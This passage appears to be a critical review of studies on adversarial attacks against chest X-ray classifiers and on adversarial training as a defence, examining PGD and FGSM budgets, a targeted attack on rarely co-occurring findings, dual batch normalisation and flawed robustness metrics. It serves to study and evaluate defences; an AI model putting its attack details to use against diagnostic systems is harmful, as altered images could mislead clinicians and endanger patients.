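The early attacks left it unclear whether networks that score many findings at once, or that train on another hospital's images, are just as vulnerable. Ghamizi and colleagues tried to find out. Of the 16 earlier papers they reviewed, nine tested only a yes-or-no task and nine used a single network design. All 16 used one dataset each, and only five considered an attacker without full access to the model. The two papers with a strong defence both used adversarial training, one on a yes-or-no pneumonia model and the other on a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14.

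Ghamizi and colleagues argue that yes-or-no tests make models look too robust, because multi-label classifiers are easier to attack. This can't apply to the best-known result, since Finlayson and colleagues' attack had already reduced a two-class model to 0% accuracy. Ghamizi and colleagues also cite Ma and colleagues as finding that vulnerability falls as classes are added, but in most of that paper's results at a perturbation size of 0.3/255, it rises.

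### The models and the attack

Six of the seven models were DenseNet-121 networks from an open-source library described in *TorchXRayVision* (2021). Five were each trained on a single dataset: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, PadChest, MIMIC-CXR or the RSNA Pneumonia Challenge (26,684 images). The sixth DenseNet and the seventh model, a ResNet-50, were each trained on several datasets combined. Each model gave scores for 18 findings and had an average AUC above 0.79.

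Ghamizi and colleagues drew 5,120 test images at random from each of ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest. Their main attack was PGD with a budget of 1/255 and 25 steps. They also tried budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255 and step counts from 1 to 50.

### How k-robust accuracy works

Because one radiograph can show several findings, Ghamizi and colleagues proposed a new measure. It compares the k findings that the model scores highest with the top k findings in the label:

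k-accuracy = (number of findings in both lists) / k

The k-robust accuracy measures how well a model's k highest scores match an image's labelled findings after an attack, averaged over all attacked images. Suppose an image is labelled with fluid around the lung, atelectasis and an enlarged heart. After an attack, the model's three highest scores are for fluid, infiltration (a vague term for a shadow on the lung) and atelectasis. Two of the three match, so this image scores 67% at k = 3.

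At k = 1, the same image shows a flaw in the measure. The label gives all three findings a value of 1, so the computer has to break the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical order. If the rule picks atelectasis, the model scores zero for ranking fluid first, even though the label includes fluid.

Images with none of the 14 findings are a bigger problem. They make up more than half of ChestX-ray14, and Wang and colleagues label each one with a row of zeros. All the findings then tie, so whichever one is picked as the "correct" answer is a finding the patient doesn't have. A model that rightly gives every finding a low probability is counted as correct only if its highest score happens to match that arbitrary pick. Ghamizi and colleagues do not explain how they broke ties or whether they left these images out.

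The table gives their results for white-box attacks, as percentages.

| Training data | ChestX-ray14 images, k = 1 | ChestX-ray14 images, k = 3 | CheXpert images, k = 1 | CheXpert images, k = 3 | PadChest images, k = 1 | PadChest images, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.78 | 21.41 | 34.38 | 43.03 | 3.31 | 13.88 |
| CheXpert | 1.62 | 6.28 | 0.88 | 9.03 | 1.31 | 19.47 |
| PadChest | 8.25 | 34.94 | 11.78 | 22.66 | 12.06 | 53.59 |
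| MIMIC-CXR | 8.16 | 27.94 | 5.72 | 40.84 | 17.47 | 49.25 |
| RSNA | 8.09 | 21.16 | 5.38 | 17.00 | 7.22 | 16.38 |
| Combined, DenseNet-121 | 4.78 | 32.12 | 5.56 | 19.09 | 8.62 | 37.69 |
| Combined, ResNet-50 | 3.31 | 22.25 | 2.56 | 30.91 | 11.44 | 39.31 |

On ChestX-ray14 images, the ChestX-ray14 model ranks first at k = 1 but fifth at k = 3, where the PadChest model ranks first. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that mixing datasets makes models less robust, but this also depends on k, because the combined DenseNet-121 ranks near the bottom at k = 1 and second at k = 3.

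Some of these differences probably come from the label lists. CheXpert has no label for infiltration, the most common finding in ChestX-ray14, so a model trained on CheXpert never learned to report it. The RSNA model learned only two findings, pneumonia and lung opacity. ChestX-ray14 has no label for lung opacity, and only 1,353 of its images are labeled with pneumonia, about 1% of the total and under 3% of those with any finding. The RSNA model still scored 8.09% under attack, and most of that score must come from arbitrary ties or from outputs it never learned to use.

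### Were the 100% success rates overstated?

Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of 100% success for PGD on chest X-rays are "far from true". But they don't report the same models' k-accuracy on clean images, which a reader needs to judge that conclusion from k-robust accuracy. A k-robust accuracy of 13.78% could mean that the attack greatly reduced a high clean score or that it barely changed a clean score of 15%.

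The average AUC can't substitute for k-accuracy, because AUC compares different patients' scores for one finding, whereas k-accuracy compares one patient's scores for different findings. Suppose a model gives hernia a probability of 0.02 in every patient who has one and 0.01 in everyone else. Its AUC for hernia is a perfect 1.0. But if its probability for infiltration never drops below 0.10, hernia will never be its top finding.

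A much smaller experiment includes a baseline, which makes the damage from its attack clear. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) fine-tuned a DenseNet-121 to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, then attacked 150 test images with a weak, one-step method. At ε = 0.021, accuracy fell from 89.3% (134 correct answers) to 62.0% (93), so the attack changed at least 41 answers from right to wrong.

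Ghamizi and colleagues attacked each DenseNet-121 with images computed on that model and on the other five. The transfer attacks give a clue to the missing baseline for these models. The table shows the k = 1 results on ChestX-ray14 images.

| Model under attack | Attack computed on the model itself (%) | Attacks computed on the other five models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.78 | 15.66–15.81 |
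| CheXpert | 1.62 | 1.31–1.38 |
| PadChest | 8.25 | 9.00–9.97 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 8.16 | 8.00–8.47 |
| RSNA | 8.09 | 7.09–7.28 |
| Combined | 4.78 | 2.25–2.53 |

The five transfer attacks on the ChestX-ray14 model gave almost identical scores, differing by about eight images out of 5,120. One of the five came from the RSNA model, which covers only two findings, and it is unlikely to have done the same damage as an attack from a model trained on several datasets. More likely, none of the five had much effect, and the model's clean score was around 15.7%. If so, the white-box attack lowered the score by only two percentage points.

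The choice of baseline also changes the success rate. Ghamizi and colleagues define it as one minus robust accuracy, which gives 86% for the ChestX-ray14 model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) counts only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. By that definition, the same model's drop from a clean score of 15.7% to 13.78% would be a success rate of roughly 12%.

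So these results don't contradict the earlier ones. Finlayson et al. and Ma et al. measured ordinary accuracy on models that had to choose one class, starting from clean accuracies between 84% and 95%. Ma et al.'s PGD attack used the same 1/255 budget and reduced accuracy to 0%. Multi-label models may be harder to attack, but k-robust accuracy without a baseline can't show that.

### An attack on findings that rarely occur together

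Some wrong answers are more dangerous than others, and Ghamizi and colleagues wanted an attack that reflected this. They assumed that confusing two findings that often appear together does less harm than confusing two that rarely do. In ChestX-ray14, for example, infiltration often appears with atelectasis but rarely with pneumothorax.

The attack starts from the model's top finding, y*. From a table of how often findings occur together, the attacker builds a target, C(y*), with high values for findings that rarely accompany y*. PGD then moves the image towards that target:

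x₍t+1₎ = Π( x₍t₎ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x₍t₎, C(y*))) )

The minus sign makes each step reduce the loss, which here measures the distance from the target. A second measure, RISK, multiplies the model's output for each finding by that finding's target value and adds up the products. A higher RISK means the model's output contains more unlikely combinations.

In CheXpert, for example, atelectasis appears in 64% of studies with consolidation and an enlarged heart in 15%, according to *C2A* (2026). If the target values are one minus those rates, they are 0.36 and 0.85. If the attack then lowers the probability of atelectasis from 0.60 to 0.10 and raises that of an enlarged heart from 0.10 to 0.80, the combined contribution of these two findings to RISK rises from 0.30 to 0.72.

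Ghamizi and colleagues ran the attack with three different loss functions on ChestX-ray14 images. At k = 1, the ChestX-ray14 model's score fell from 13.78% under ordinary PGD to between 2.69% and 3.07%. The PadChest model's score fell from 8.25% to below 1%, and the RSNA model's from 8.09% to zero.

They present the targeted attack as more dangerous, but its results also show that the untargeted attack missed many harmful changes. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong answer, including those the targeted attack produced. If both attacks had the same budget, the ChestX-ray14 model's robust accuracy was at most 2.69%, not 13.78%.

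The loss function may explain why ordinary PGD missed these changes. PGD raises the total loss over 18 findings, which it can do without changing which finding ranks first. Suppose a patient has one finding, which the model gives a probability of 0.90, and the other 17 are at 0.05. Raising all 17 to 0.80 adds 26.5 to the loss, but the true finding still ranks first. Lowering the true finding to 0.04 instead adds only 3.1, but the k = 1 score drops from 100% to zero. An attack that follows the loss could easily make the first change rather than the second.

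RISK is a poor guide to harm. If an attack hides a pneumothorax by pushing every score close to zero, RISK is also close to zero, even though the missed alert could have saved the patient's life. A finding can also get a high target value simply because it is rare. Hernia, for example, appears in only 227 ChestX-ray14 images, so it seldom appears with other findings. A measure of clinical harm would need weights from clinicians who know what happens when a model misses or wrongly reports each finding.

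The other measures also differ on which model is safest. The RSNA model looked the most robust by mean squared error and cross-entropy, which Ghamizi and colleagues used to measure how far an attack moved the outputs, but its k-robust accuracy was 0% at both k = 1 and k = 3.

### When a larger budget raises accuracy

As Ghamizi and colleagues increased the perturbation budget, k-robust accuracy at k = 1 rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. A larger budget can't make a model more robust, because it allows every change that the smaller budget allowed. If a change of half a grey level is enough to fool the model, an attacker allowed four grey levels can make the same change.

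This can be written as a rule. Let S(ε) be all the images within a budget ε of the original, and A(ε) the model's accuracy when the attacker picks the worst image in S(ε) for every patient. Then:

if ε₁ < ε₂, then S(ε₁) is contained in S(ε₂), so A(ε₂) ≤ A(ε₁)

Measured accuracy is an upper limit on A(ε), so the true accuracy at the larger budget is at most 3.84%, and the measured 8.06% is at least 4.22 points too high. The attacker could have fooled the model on about 216 more of the 5,120 images by reusing the changes found at the smaller budget.

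Ghamizi and colleagues noticed the rise and suggested that 25 steps might be too few to search the larger space. They found that increasing the steps from 5 to 50 made little difference, but they report this check only for the smallest budget, where the search is easiest.

The measure may be a better explanation. As the budget grew from 0.5/255 to 4/255, the score at k = 3 fell from 34.56% to 13%, so the attack was changing the models' outputs substantially. At k = 1, more than 96% of the answers already counted as wrong at the smallest budget. When an attack reorders the findings in those images, some wrong answers will become right by chance. More steps wouldn't fix this. The attacker would need a loss that pushes the label's top finding below at least one other, and to keep the worst result found for each image across all budgets.

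Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) had already published a checklist that covers these problems in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They wrote it for people testing defences, but much of it applies to any attack. They ask for accuracy on clean images, and they recommend checking that a larger budget makes the attack succeed more often and that white-box attacks do better than transfer attacks. Ghamizi and colleagues' k = 1 results fail both checks. On the CheXpert, RSNA and combined models, every transfer attack produced a lower score than the white-box attack. That can be a sign of gradient masking, but these models had no defence, and an attack that optimises the wrong quantity would give the same pattern.

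A rise in accuracy is less surprising with a one-step attack, because a single full-sized step can overshoot a harmful change that a smaller step would have found. Gabriel and Yusuf measured 62.0% accuracy at ε = 0.021 and 64.0% at ε = 0.043. The sample was small enough that chance could also explain this difference of three images.

### Attack success and visible distortion

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) asked whether attacks that distort an image more are more likely to succeed. They tested four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. The images came from CheXpert and three collections of skin, eye and tissue images. The study covered 3,500 configurations, using seven attacks at five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and every pairing of source and target networks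 within each family.

They compared the attack success rate with three measures of distortion. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when two images are identical. The peak signal-to-noise ratio and the L2 distance are based on the size of the pixel changes. The three measures agreed closely with one another, but success hardly correlated with any of them. Its correlation with SSIM was −0.11 across all configurations and −0.001 on CheXpert.

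On CheXpert, 79.6% of white-box attacks and 52.8% of transfer attacks succeeded against convolutional networks. Both kinds succeeded 100% of the time against the transformers. Curl and colleagues suggest that CheXpert's multiple labels make attacks harder to transfer between convolutional networks.

Many of these figures have a simpler explanation, which is that Curl and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet without fine-tuning them on the medical images. Such a network needs a new final layer to report chest findings, and that layer's weights are random until trained. The original final layer outputs only the names of everyday objects. Either way, the network hasn't learned the medical task.

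This makes the success rate almost meaningless, because Curl and colleagues define it as the share of images that the network misclassifies after the attack, including those it would have got wrong anyway. A network that guesses at random among the nine classes in the tissue dataset would be wrong about 89% of the time without any attack. A success rate of 100% could come from a network that gets every clean image wrong. The 79.6% on CheXpert is therefore no evidence of how easily an attacker could fool a trained chest X-ray classifier.

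It would also explain why the budget made so little difference. For the convolutional networks, white-box success stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% while the budget grew sixteenfold. If a network already misclassifies most images, a larger perturbation can add few errors. Success would then vary mostly with the network and dataset, while distortion varies mostly with the budget, so success and distortion would hardly correlate.

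Fine-tuning alone might not have revealed an effect of size, because the smallest budget Curl and colleagues tested was twice the one at which PGD completely defeated Ma and colleagues' models. They would also have needed to test budgets below 1/255.

Measuring distortion is still worthwhile, because a success rate doesn't show whether a radiologist would notice the change. For PGD, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* reports an average SSIM of 0.81 for the attacked images and an AUC for atelectasis under attack that ranged from 0.45 for a DenseNet to 0.75 for a ResNet. But SSIM is an average over the whole image, so it can stay high when an attack visibly alters one small area, such as the edge of a collapsed lung. Only a test with radiologists could establish whether they would notice.

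## Adversarial training on CheXpert and ChestX-ray14

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on clean images, because it suppresses faint image features that help with diagnosis. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, reported that this loss disappears on chest radiographs if the training set is large enough and the network normalises clean and attacked images separately. Their paper is the strongest published case that a chest X-ray classifier can be both accurate and robust.

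Han and colleagues trained three versions of a ResNet-50 on 191,027 frontal radiographs from CheXpert, scaled to 256 × 256 pixels. One had standard training, one had ordinary adversarial training, and one had adversarial training with dual batch normalisation, which gives the network two sets of normalisation values. The training attack was PGD with ten steps of 0.0025 and a perturbation budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels. They tested all three versions on 202 CheXpert images that three radiologists had labelled, and on 22,433 images from the NIH collection behind ChestX-ray14.

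### Batch normalisation with two sets of values

A batch normalisation layer rescales each feature before passing it on:

x̂ = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

During training, μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images, while γ and β are a learned scale and shift. The network also keeps running averages of μ and σ to use after training, when it may have only one patient's image to classify.

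Mixing clean and attacked images in a batch can distort this rescaling. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 on attacked ones. In a batch split equally between them, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.4. A clean image with a value of 3 is one standard deviation above the clean mean, but the layer rescales it to 0, so a strong response reaches the next layer as an average one.

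Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that mixing clean and attacked images can badly weaken adversarial training. They trained 152-layer networks on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255 and attacked them with 2,000 steps of PGD. A network trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images kept 20.9% accuracy under attack, while one trained only on attacked images kept 39.2%. They then trained a network on both kinds of image with separate normalisation layers for each. It kept 38.3% accuracy under attack when using the layers trained on attacked images, and had 79.3% accuracy on clean images when using the layers trained on clean images. Xie and Yuille tested these two settings separately because nobody knows in advance whether an image has been altered.

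Han and colleagues used the same method. For each batch of 64 radiographs, the training program computes attacked copies. It passes the clean images through the network using one set of normalisation values and the attacked copies using another, then adds the two losses and updates the weights. Both kinds of image use the same convolutional filters.

### Clean performance on a very small test set

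Han and colleagues' 2020 preprint lists the AUCs on clean CheXpert images for models trained on the full dataset:

| Finding | Standard training | Adversarial training with dual batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.798 | 0.853 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) | 0.937 | 0.927 |
| Consolidation | 0.918 | 0.936 |
| Pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.794 |
| Atelectasis | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.865 | 0.791 |
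| Fluid around the lungs | 0.912 | 0.931 |

Four AUCs rose and three fell, and the average slipped from 0.871 to 0.864. Han and colleagues found no significant differences and concluded that the two models were equally accurate. A test on 202 images can't establish that, because some findings were very rare among them. For pneumothorax, the standard model had a sensitivity of 0.714 and a specificity of 0.795, and the dual model had 0.569 and 0.995. These figures fit a test set with seven pneumothorax images and 195 others. The standard model would then have caught five of the seven with 40 false alarms, and the dual model four with one.

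With only seven cases, a standard formula gives the AUC a margin of error of about ±0.17. The published 95% confidence intervals are much narrower, at 0.836 to 0.895 for the standard model and 0.748 to 0.834 for the dual model. They don't overlap, which would normally indicate a real difference, but the p-value for the same comparison is 0.33. The p-value is more believable because the intervals are far too narrow for so few cases.

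Han and colleagues also counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001. With seven cases, the AUC for pneumothorax would have to fall by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 to meet that standard, depending on how closely the two models' errors match. The test could therefore have missed a serious loss of accuracy.

To test the effect of dataset size, Han and colleagues also trained the models on 1% of the images (1,910) and 10% (19,103). In their chart of the AUCs, the dual model improves with more data for most findings. For an enlarged heart, oedema and pneumothorax, ordinary adversarial training improved little between 10% of the images and the full set, while the dual model kept improving. This supports their claim that both a large dataset and separate normalisation help clean performance, although each comparison rests on the same 202 test images, which limits how much it can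 show.

Pneumonia was the clearest exception, as both adversarially trained models were less accurate and gave less stable results than the standard one. At the chosen thresholds, the standard and dual models both detected every case, but specificity fell from 0.727 with the standard model to 0.588 with the dual model, or about 14 more false alarms for every 100 patients without pneumonia. Han and colleagues suggest the models had too few positive cases to learn from, since only 2.4% of CheXpert is positive for pneumonia.

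That explanation doesn't fit their training labels. They counted uncertain labels as positive for every finding except consolidation, and the preprint lists 20,656 radiographs with pneumonia, about 9% of the collection. Consolidation had only 12,983, yet its AUC rose. The quality of the labels may matter more than their number. If 2.4% of the images are clearly positive for pneumonia, about three quarters of the pneumonia labels came from uncertain reports. Adversarial training then teaches the network to keep predicting labels that may be wrong. Chance could also explain part of the drop, because pneumonia was probably rare in the test set too.

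Han and colleagues also ran a much larger test on a random fifth of the NIH images, which should contain roughly 1,060 images labelled pneumothorax, 560 labelled with an enlarged heart and 460 labelled oedema. The dual model did better than the model with ordinary adversarial training and came close to the standard model. It was slightly worse than the standard model for an enlarged heart, oedema and atelectasis, although it had been ahead on two of those three in the small CheXpert test.

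Han and colleagues offer two reasons for the gap. The two hospitals' images differ in brightness range, and robust models generally need more data than standard ones to work on new images. Software assigned the NIH labels, and random label errors tend to hide differences between models, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

### Two classifiers in one set of weights

A hospital using the dual model would have to choose one set of normalisation values for all its images. Han and colleagues attribute the model's accuracy to the values learned from clean images and its robustness to those learned from attacked images, so its AUCs on clean images presumably come from the clean-image values. Their evidence of robustness is a chart showing that performance falls only slightly as the attack grows stronger, but they made it with the model that had ordinary adversarial training. Neither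 the article nor the preprint's supplement reports an attack on the dual model using the clean-image values.

Several of their other results suggest that such an attack would succeed. Adversarial training works by making the loss change less when the pixels change. Han and colleagues found this smoothing when they used the attacked values but not when they used the clean ones, and they gave its absence as the reason the clean values preserve accuracy. But if the loss still rises steeply when pixels change, an attacker can use that slope.

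They also measured how similar the network's layers were to one another. With the clean values, the pattern resembled that of the standard network, and with the attacked values it resembled that of the network with ordinary adversarial training. The model therefore seems to contain two classifiers that share filters. The dual model's clean performance also hardly changed when they raised the training budget from 0.005 to 0.04, about ten grey levels. This makes sense if the training attack has little effect on the classifier that handles clean images.

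In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer ResNet on clean and attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used an attack budget of 8/255 in training, then attacked the trained network with ten-step PGD and with AutoAttack. They also separated batch normalisation's statistics (μ and σ) from its learned scale and shift (γ and β).

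| Normalisation in training | Values used in the test | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of everything | Shared | 88.06 | 49.75 | 7.03 |
| Two sets of everything | Clean | 94.91 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Two sets of everything | Attacked | 82.77 | 51.33 | 46.19 |
| Two scales and shifts, shared statistics | Clean | 94.74 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Two scales and shifts, shared statistics | Attacked | 81.86 | 50.99 | 44.63 |
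| Two sets of statistics, shared scale and shift | Clean | 89.22 | 49.48 | 42.95 |
| Two sets of statistics, shared scale and shift | Attacked | 85.49 | 49.39 | 42.96 |

With two sets of everything, the method Han and colleagues used, the setting with the best clean accuracy (94.91%) had only 0.10% accuracy under attack. The setting with the best accuracy under attack (46.19%) had 82.77% accuracy on clean images. Reporting only the two best figures would therefore combine results that no single setting achieves.

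The table also casts doubt on the original reason for separate normalisation. Giving the network two sets of scales and shifts, with statistics from mixed batches, had nearly the same effect as giving it two sets of statistics as well. Zhang and colleagues also found that clean and attacked images had similar statistics under the same scale and shift. The large differences in earlier work came partly from comparing layers that had learned different scales.

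The network best combined accuracy and robustness when it had two sets of statistics but a shared scale and shift. With the clean statistics, its accuracy was 89.22% on clean images and 42.95% under AutoAttack. This makes it usable as a single classifier, although its clean accuracy is almost six points lower than in the vulnerable setting. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the same setting had 86.35% accuracy on clean images but 0.00% under AutoAttack.

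These results don't prove that Han and colleagues' accurate classifier is just as fragile. Han and colleagues used a budget about a sixth as large, and the filters the accurate classifier shares with the robust one might give it some protection. Other researchers could test this by attacking the dual model with its clean values, using strong PGD and a version of AutoAttack adapted to several findings, at budgets around 0.005. They wouldn't need to train a new model, because the trained weights are published.

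A detector could choose between the two sets of values for each image, but any altered image it judged clean would go to the accurate, vulnerable classifier.

Other researchers have tried to remove the choice. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024), the network uses separate normalisation during training but afterwards classifies every image with the layers trained on attacked images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, removed the batch normalisation layers and rescaled the filter weights instead. On ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255, their 50-layer network had 74.06% accuracy on clean images, only two points below that of standard training, and 23.56% under PGD. A comparable network with batch normalisation had 59.28% and 13.57%. Even without batch normalisation,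 the network still misclassified most of the attacked images.

### Radiologists' ratings of saliency maps

Han and colleagues also found that adversarial training made their models' saliency maps easier to interpret. The maps display the same pixel slopes that FGSM uses, and a short approximation shows why adversarial training changes them. For a small budget, the worst attack raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values:

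L(x + δ*) ≈ L(x) + ε · Σ |slope at each pixel|

Training the network to keep the loss low under attack therefore also reduces that sum. The network can reduce it by becoming insensitive to most pixels and staying sensitive mainly to those it needs.

Six radiologists rated the maps for 100 images of each type, on a scale from 0 to 5. The table gives their average ratings.

| Images | Standard training | Ordinary adversarial training | Dual batch normalisation |
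|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Chest CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

On this scale, 2 meant a doubtful, moderate match between the map and the disease, and 3 meant a definite but partial match, so even the best chest X-ray maps fell short of a definite partial match on average. All six radiologists ranked the three models in the same order for X-rays, but their average ratings for the dual model, which had the best maps, ranged from 2.12 to 3.30. One radiologist rated ordinary adversarial training and the dual model almost the same (2.49 and 2.52).

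A control experiment makes it less likely that just any alteration to the training images would have worked as well. One radiologist rated the maps that models trained with random pixel noise produced for 100 chest X-rays. These maps scored 1.14 with weaker noise and 1.35 with stronger noise, compared with 2.14 for maps from adversarial training.

All six raters co-wrote the paper, so they had an interest in the result. They could probably also recognise many of the standard model's maps, which looked almost like noise. The gap between 0.57 and 2.20 is large enough that bias is unlikely to explain all of it. The smaller gap between 2.20 and 2.69 still needs to be confirmed by independent radiologists who don't know which model produced each map.

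Han and colleagues also don't specify which normalisation values they used for the dual model's maps. If they used the values for attacked images, the maps explain a different classifier from the one with the high clean AUC. A map can also point to the right area when the diagnosis is wrong. Han and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether such maps make radiologists more accurate.

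### Two studies of multi-label models

Two other studies tested adversarial training on multi-label chest X-ray classifiers with a single set of normalisation values. Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, trained a DenseNet-121 on six CheXpert labels. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, used CheXNet on the 14 findings in ChestX-ray14.

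| Test | Rao and colleagues, AUC | Xu and colleagues, AUC | Xu and colleagues, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, before adversarial training | 0.878 | 0.807 | 86.5% |
| PGD, before | 0.027 | 0.308 | 45.5% |
| Clean images, after | 0.876 | Not reported | Not reported |
| PGD, after | 0.807 | Not reported | 81.6% |

Rao and colleagues report that adversarial training raised the AUC under attack from 0.027 to 0.807, but the two figures probably come from very different attack budgets. They attacked the undefended model with ε = 0.3, which is about 77 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They trained the defended model with ε = 4/255 and probably tested it at the same budget, though they do not say so clearly. On the same pixel scale, the first budget is about 19 times as large as the second. The defended model's AUC also fell sharply when they increased the budget, so the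 reported rise greatly overstates the benefit of the training.

The attacked AUC of 0.807 may also be too high, because Rao and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images and gave the clean loss 60% of the weight. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a network trained on a similar mixture kept 49.75% accuracy under ten steps of PGD but only 7.03% under AutoAttack. Xie and Yuille also found that ImageNet networks trained on mixtures kept losing accuracy as the number of PGD steps rose from 10 to 2,000. Rao and colleagues tested FGSM, PGD and three related gradient attacks, which gave AUCs between 0.804 and 0.858. All five attacks rely on the same kind of gradient, so their similar results don't rule out gradient masking.

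More steps or a larger budget can't weaken a properly run white-box attack, although Rao and colleagues concluded from their tests on undefended models that too much of either weakens an attack. The attacker can compute the loss after every step and save the most harmful image, so 50 steps can't do worse than the first ten. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, as with Ghamizi and colleagues' budgets.

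Their white-box AUC fell sharply over the first ten steps and then went up and down, so it doesn't show a steady weakening with more steps either. A fixed step size can cause this, because the attack keeps stepping past the worst point and back. PGD is also designed to raise the loss on each image separately, while AUC depends on how the scores rank across patients, so the AUC can rise slightly even as the loss grows.

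The effect of the budget ε suggests a problem with the attack settings. With 40 steps, the AUC began to rise again when ε passed about 0.25 for one attack and when ε reached 0.3 for PGD. As the budget grew, the distance between clean and attacked images stopped increasing and then fell, so the attacks were no longer using the additional budget.

However, more steps can weaken a transfer attack, as Rao and colleagues also observed. Each extra step fits the change more closely to the source network, including quirks that the target network may not share. The attacker can't just keep the best image, because the loss on the source network doesn't show which image will fool the target.

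Rao and colleagues proposed a defence that combines adversarial training with pixel deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. They report that it beats adversarial training alone when ε is above 0.03. But they tested the adversarially trained model with a white-box attack and the combined defence with a transfer attack, which used images computed on an undefended DenseNet-121.

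Xu and colleagues used the same attack budget before and after adversarial training, 4/255 with four steps of PGD, so their accuracies are easier to compare. Randomly varying the budget and number of steps during adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 81.6% to 83.9%. However, four steps make a weak test, and they didn't report the defended model's accuracy on clean images or its AUC on either kind of image.

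The missing AUC matters because accuracy is a poor measure for this task. Xu and colleagues' accuracy most likely averages 14 yes-or-no decisions for each image. ChestX-ray14 has about 81,000 positive labels among 1.57 million such decisions, so a model that always predicted "absent" would be right about 95% of the time, under any attack. An accuracy of 83.9% could come from a model that still recognises disease under attack, with an AUC well above 0.5, or from one that now rarely reports disease, whose AUC could be close to 0.5.

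Another test by Xu and colleagues gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. They applied gradually changing distortions such as blur, rotation and artificial snow, and counted how often the prediction changed from one image to the next. For CheXNet, the rate fell from 38.09% before adversarial training to 0.3% after it, and for their skin and eye disease models it fell to 0.0%. Either a highly stable classifier or one that gives nearly the same answer for every patient would produce such figures.

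The results for their skin model strengthen the suspicion. After ordinary adversarial training, its accuracy under attack was 80.2%. Most of the skin accuracies in the paper are consistent with the 379-image test set of the 2016 ISIC skin cancer challenge, in which 304 lesions were benign. A model that classified every lesion as benign would also score 80.2% on that set.

Accuracy and AUC diverged sharply under another attack in the same study. Xu and colleagues trained a second network to generate perturbations, so that attacking a new image takes only one pass through that network. With a budget of 11, presumably in grey levels, this attack cut CheXNet's accuracy on the validation images to 39.5% but its AUC only to 0.748. The attack had probably shifted many scores across the threshold without changing their order much. A hospital would see many wrong alerts, although performance measured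 by AUC would seem only modestly worse.

### One-step training on COVID-19 radiographs

The best scores after adversarial training come from a three-class task. Yang, Bennett and Duncan (2023), in *Robust and Interpretable COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest X-ray Images using Adversarial Training*, trained models to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. They used 33,920 radiographs from ten collections, 6,788 of them for testing, and trained each model 15 times. They also tried adversarial training on six of their 21 network designs, using FGSM with ε = 0.02 (about five grey levels) for both training and testing.

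| Network | Clean, before (%) | FGSM, before (%) | Clean, after (%) | FGSM, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2S | 97.03 | 64.59 | 96.21 | 95.03 |
| InceptionV3 | 93.89 | 45.72 | 93.91 | 92.17 |
| Xception | 95.18 | 47.01 | 94.42 | 94.01 |
| ResNet50V2 | 94.23 | 68.95 | 95.28 | 93.13 |
| VGG19 | 94.38 | 51.11 | 92.44 | 92.70 |
| DenseNet201 | 95.28 | 61.20 | 96.18 | 94.82 |

After adversarial training, the clean accuracy of all six networks stayed within two points of its original value, and accuracy under attack rose above 92%. Yang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training didn't harm performance on unaltered images. But they tested the defended models only with FGSM, the weak attack used in training, which had left even the undefended models with between 46% and 69% accuracy. Ma and colleagues' PGD attack reduced undefended pneumothorax models to 0% accuracy with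 a fifth of that perturbation budget.

A network trained on FGSM can learn to resist that attack's single full-sized step without becoming robust to smaller steps. FGSM also uses the correct label to decide which pixels to brighten, so the resulting pattern can reveal that label to the network. After adversarial training, VGG19 was slightly more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it is a reason to repeat the test with PGD and AutoAttack, since an effective attack should not make a model more accurate.

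Yang and colleagues also compared heatmaps of the areas that influenced the models' answers. After adversarial training, VGG19's heatmaps concentrated more on the lungs and looked closer to radiologists' markings, although the researchers judged this only by eye. Both versions of VGG19 still responded to text printed on the radiographs, which can indicate where an image came from and therefore which diagnosis is likely. An attack limited to five grey levels can't erase white letters on a black background, because the contrast between them is far greater. A model that relies on such text could therefore stay accurate under attack without recognising the disease any better.

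## What adversarial training removes from a pneumonia model

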